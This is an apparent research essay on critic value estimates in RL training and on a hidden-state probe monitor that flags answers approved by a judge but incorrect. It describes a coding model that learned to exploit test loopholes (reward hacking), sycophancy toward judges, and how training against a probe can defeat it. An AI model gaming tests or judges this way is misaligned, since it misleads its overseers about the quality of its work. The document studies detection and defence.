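The researchers tested both critics at nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 attempts. At every point, they sampled eight continuations to measure the true value. The table gives the average squared error of the estimates.

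| Part of the attempt | Partial answer only | With other scored attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The other attempts cut the error by more than half throughout. But the first critic was so poor that in the middle third it did worse than always guessing 0.5, which never gives a squared error above 0.25. The table therefore understates how much a partial answer reveals, since a better critic could have made smaller errors with the same text.

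Looking at other attempts makes the value easier to estimate, but doesn't change it. Their average score shows how often the model solves the problem, the successful ones contain the right answer, and all of them show how the model tends to proceed.

To test how much the right answer contributes by itself, the researchers trained more critics to imitate the estimates of the critic that had access to other attempts. The correlation with those estimates was 0.57 for a critic given only the partial answer and 0.70 for one also given the right answer. The right answer helps, but it doesn't replace the information in the model's other attempts. A critic given only the model's success rate on the problem would be a useful addition, since that rate may account for much of the improvement in the first third.

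These results suggest that much of the uncertainty about an unfinished answer comes from what the reader doesn't know rather than from chance in the remaining text. How far this applies to hidden states is unclear, because the study didn't test a probe on the model that was writing. Such a probe might pick up the model's own habits, which an outside critic has to infer. But if the model is mistaken about the right answer, its hidden states may contain little that would correct the mistake.

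Better estimates also made training more effective. PPO can credit each step of an answer with a weighted sum of prediction errors,

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

where δ_t is the prediction error at step *t*. With λ = 1, the sum equals the final score minus the current value, so a mistake in an answer that ends well still gets credit. With λ = 0, each step gets only its own prediction error, which is more precise but depends entirely on the critic.

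With the critic without other attempts, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 reduced the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 17.3% to 11.5%. With the better critic, the same change raised accuracy from 16.6% to 29.3%, compared with 19.0% for GRPO. Each method trained on 1,024 new attempts, but the better critic had first learned from a large collection with 32 scored attempts per problem, and the comparison with GRPO doesn't count that earlier training. The study tested only one small model, and only on mathematics.

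This improvement is of limited use for monitoring a released model. A user's new question doesn't come with 31 scored attempts, so a monitor has to rely mostly on the answer and the hidden states that produced it.

### A monitor with two readings

People most need help finding answers that are wrong but look right. A monitor could look for these with two probes, one estimating the chance *c* that an answer is correct and the other the chance *a* that a judge will approve it. It would flag an answer when *a* is high and *c* is low, for example when *a* is above 0.8 and *c* is below 0.3.

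Several known problems should produce this pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that people may prefer replies that agree with them, and that a reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark drawn from eleven public datasets, covers both this flattery and "output style gaming", where a model uses keywords, formatting or length to raise its score without improving the answer.

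The second probe isn't always necessary. If the judge is a program or model the developer can run, they can compare its verdict on the finished answer with *c*. Predicting approval is more useful when the judge is a busy person or the answer is unfinished. The answering model's hidden states might also show whether it predicted an undeserved approval, which the judge's verdict can't show.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran the closest experiment to such a monitor. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with an incomplete set of tests that had three loopholes. One loophole let a solution return an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests measured correctness but did not affect the reward. By the end of training, the model's pass rate was 86% on the incomplete tests and 12% on the complete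 ones.

Beigi and colleagues then showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each one solved the task and whether it would pass the tests. They recorded the hidden state just before the model replied. Two other language models scored how well each reply assessed correctness and how well it anticipated the tests. Directions in the hidden states predicted high scores with AUROCs of 0.86 for correctness and 0.90 for the tests.

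The model therefore has information about both matters before it replies, but these directions are not yet the monitor's *c* and *a*. The scores measured how much understanding of the tests a reply showed, so a reading could be high because the model understands that the tests will *reject* the solution. The experiment also read the hidden states after a direct question about a finished solution, not while the model was writing one.

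A working monitor would need two probes, one trained on the complete tests' verdicts and one on the incomplete tests' verdicts. The training data would also need many cases where the verdicts differ, or the probes will rarely give different readings.

### Most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are approved but wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest. Of the 1,140 answers it flags, 980 would be false alarms.

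| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved but wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| All other answers | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged answers (14%) are real cases. For half of the flagged answers to be real cases, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

This makes the monitor a poor basis for punishing a model or blocking its answers automatically, but it could still be a good way to choose which answers people should check. Reviewers who used the monitor to choose 1,140 answers would find 160 of the 200 cases, compared with about 23 if they chose at random.

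The monitor could also help developers notice when approved-but-wrong answers become more common, even though most individual flags are false. If the number of these answers doubled to 400, the share of flagged answers would rise from 11.4% to 12.8%, a difference of about three standard errors with 10,000 answers in each sample. The comparison works only if the false alarm rate stays the same.

### The case for and against relying on it

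Such a monitor is appealing mainly because it doesn't depend on what the model says about itself, which training can distort and which may leave out important information. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the readings were also high in cases where the model's reasoning had shown no sign of the relevant knowledge but the model revealed it when asked directly. Anthropic already runs probes on hidden states during training for related reasons.

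Transfer to new tasks is a serious difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that correctness probes trained on mathematics did much worse on logic puzzles. Beigi and colleagues had better results, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, when they held out one family of loopholes at a time, but all the loopholes were in the same kind of coding task. A modest loss of accuracy on new tasks would matter a great deal. If the false alarm rate in the illustration rose to 20%, the monitor would flag 2,120 answers, and fewer than 8% of them would be real cases.

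The monitor can also miss wrong answers that the model mistakes for right ones, because both readings will probably be high. Beigi and colleagues found this kind of mistake early in training. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of loophole solutions as correct. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model stated that the solution was wrong. A monitor based on the model's own assessment would have missed most of these solutions at step 40 and caught many of them at step 200.

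I think the monitor's most important limit is that it can find only errors that the model in some sense recognises. It is therefore better suited to detecting a model that knowingly exploits its judge than to detecting honest mistakes. A catch rate of 80% on known exploits is weak evidence of how many honest mistakes remain.

Training a model to score better on a probe can make the probe less informative, because the model may learn to produce whatever raises its score instead of better answers.

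### When the same estimate would help a model tailor its answers

An estimate of expected approval could also help a model please a judge at the expense of the truth. This can happen only if the estimate matches the judge's verdict even where the judge is wrong, and if it influences what the model writes. If the model were instead guided by an accurate estimate of correctness, its answers would improve. An estimate of approval that the model never uses would be harmless in itself and useful to a monitor.

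The coding experiment shows that a model can retain information about a judge's weaknesses without exploiting them. When about 40% of the model's solutions exploited loopholes, Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests. That share fell to 3%, but the model's answers to direct questions still contained information about the loopholes about as often as before. When the old reward returned, exploits became common again after 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

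There is also some evidence for the second condition. Suppressing the directions for correctness, the tests and the loopholes together lowered the rate of exploits by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without the tests fell only from 61% to 59%. These representations therefore seem to affect how the model writes for its tests. But the intervention suppressed all three, so it doesn't show that expected approval was responsible. A better experiment would change only the approval direction while the model writes, and measure whether the model shifts towards solutions that pass the tests but fail a complete check.

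If a developer uses the estimate to guide search, a model's answers can also become tailored to the judge without the model itself using the estimate. Suppose one continuation has a 0.7 chance of being correct and a 0.7 chance of being approved, while another has chances of 0.4 and 0.9. A scorer trained on the judge's verdicts scores the second higher, while one trained on correctness scores the first higher. POISE doesn't carry this risk in the same way, because it uses the estimate as a baseline, which leaves the average update unchanged. If a model trained with POISE learns to produce answers that a flawed judge approves, the cause is the judge's score, not the probe that predicts it.
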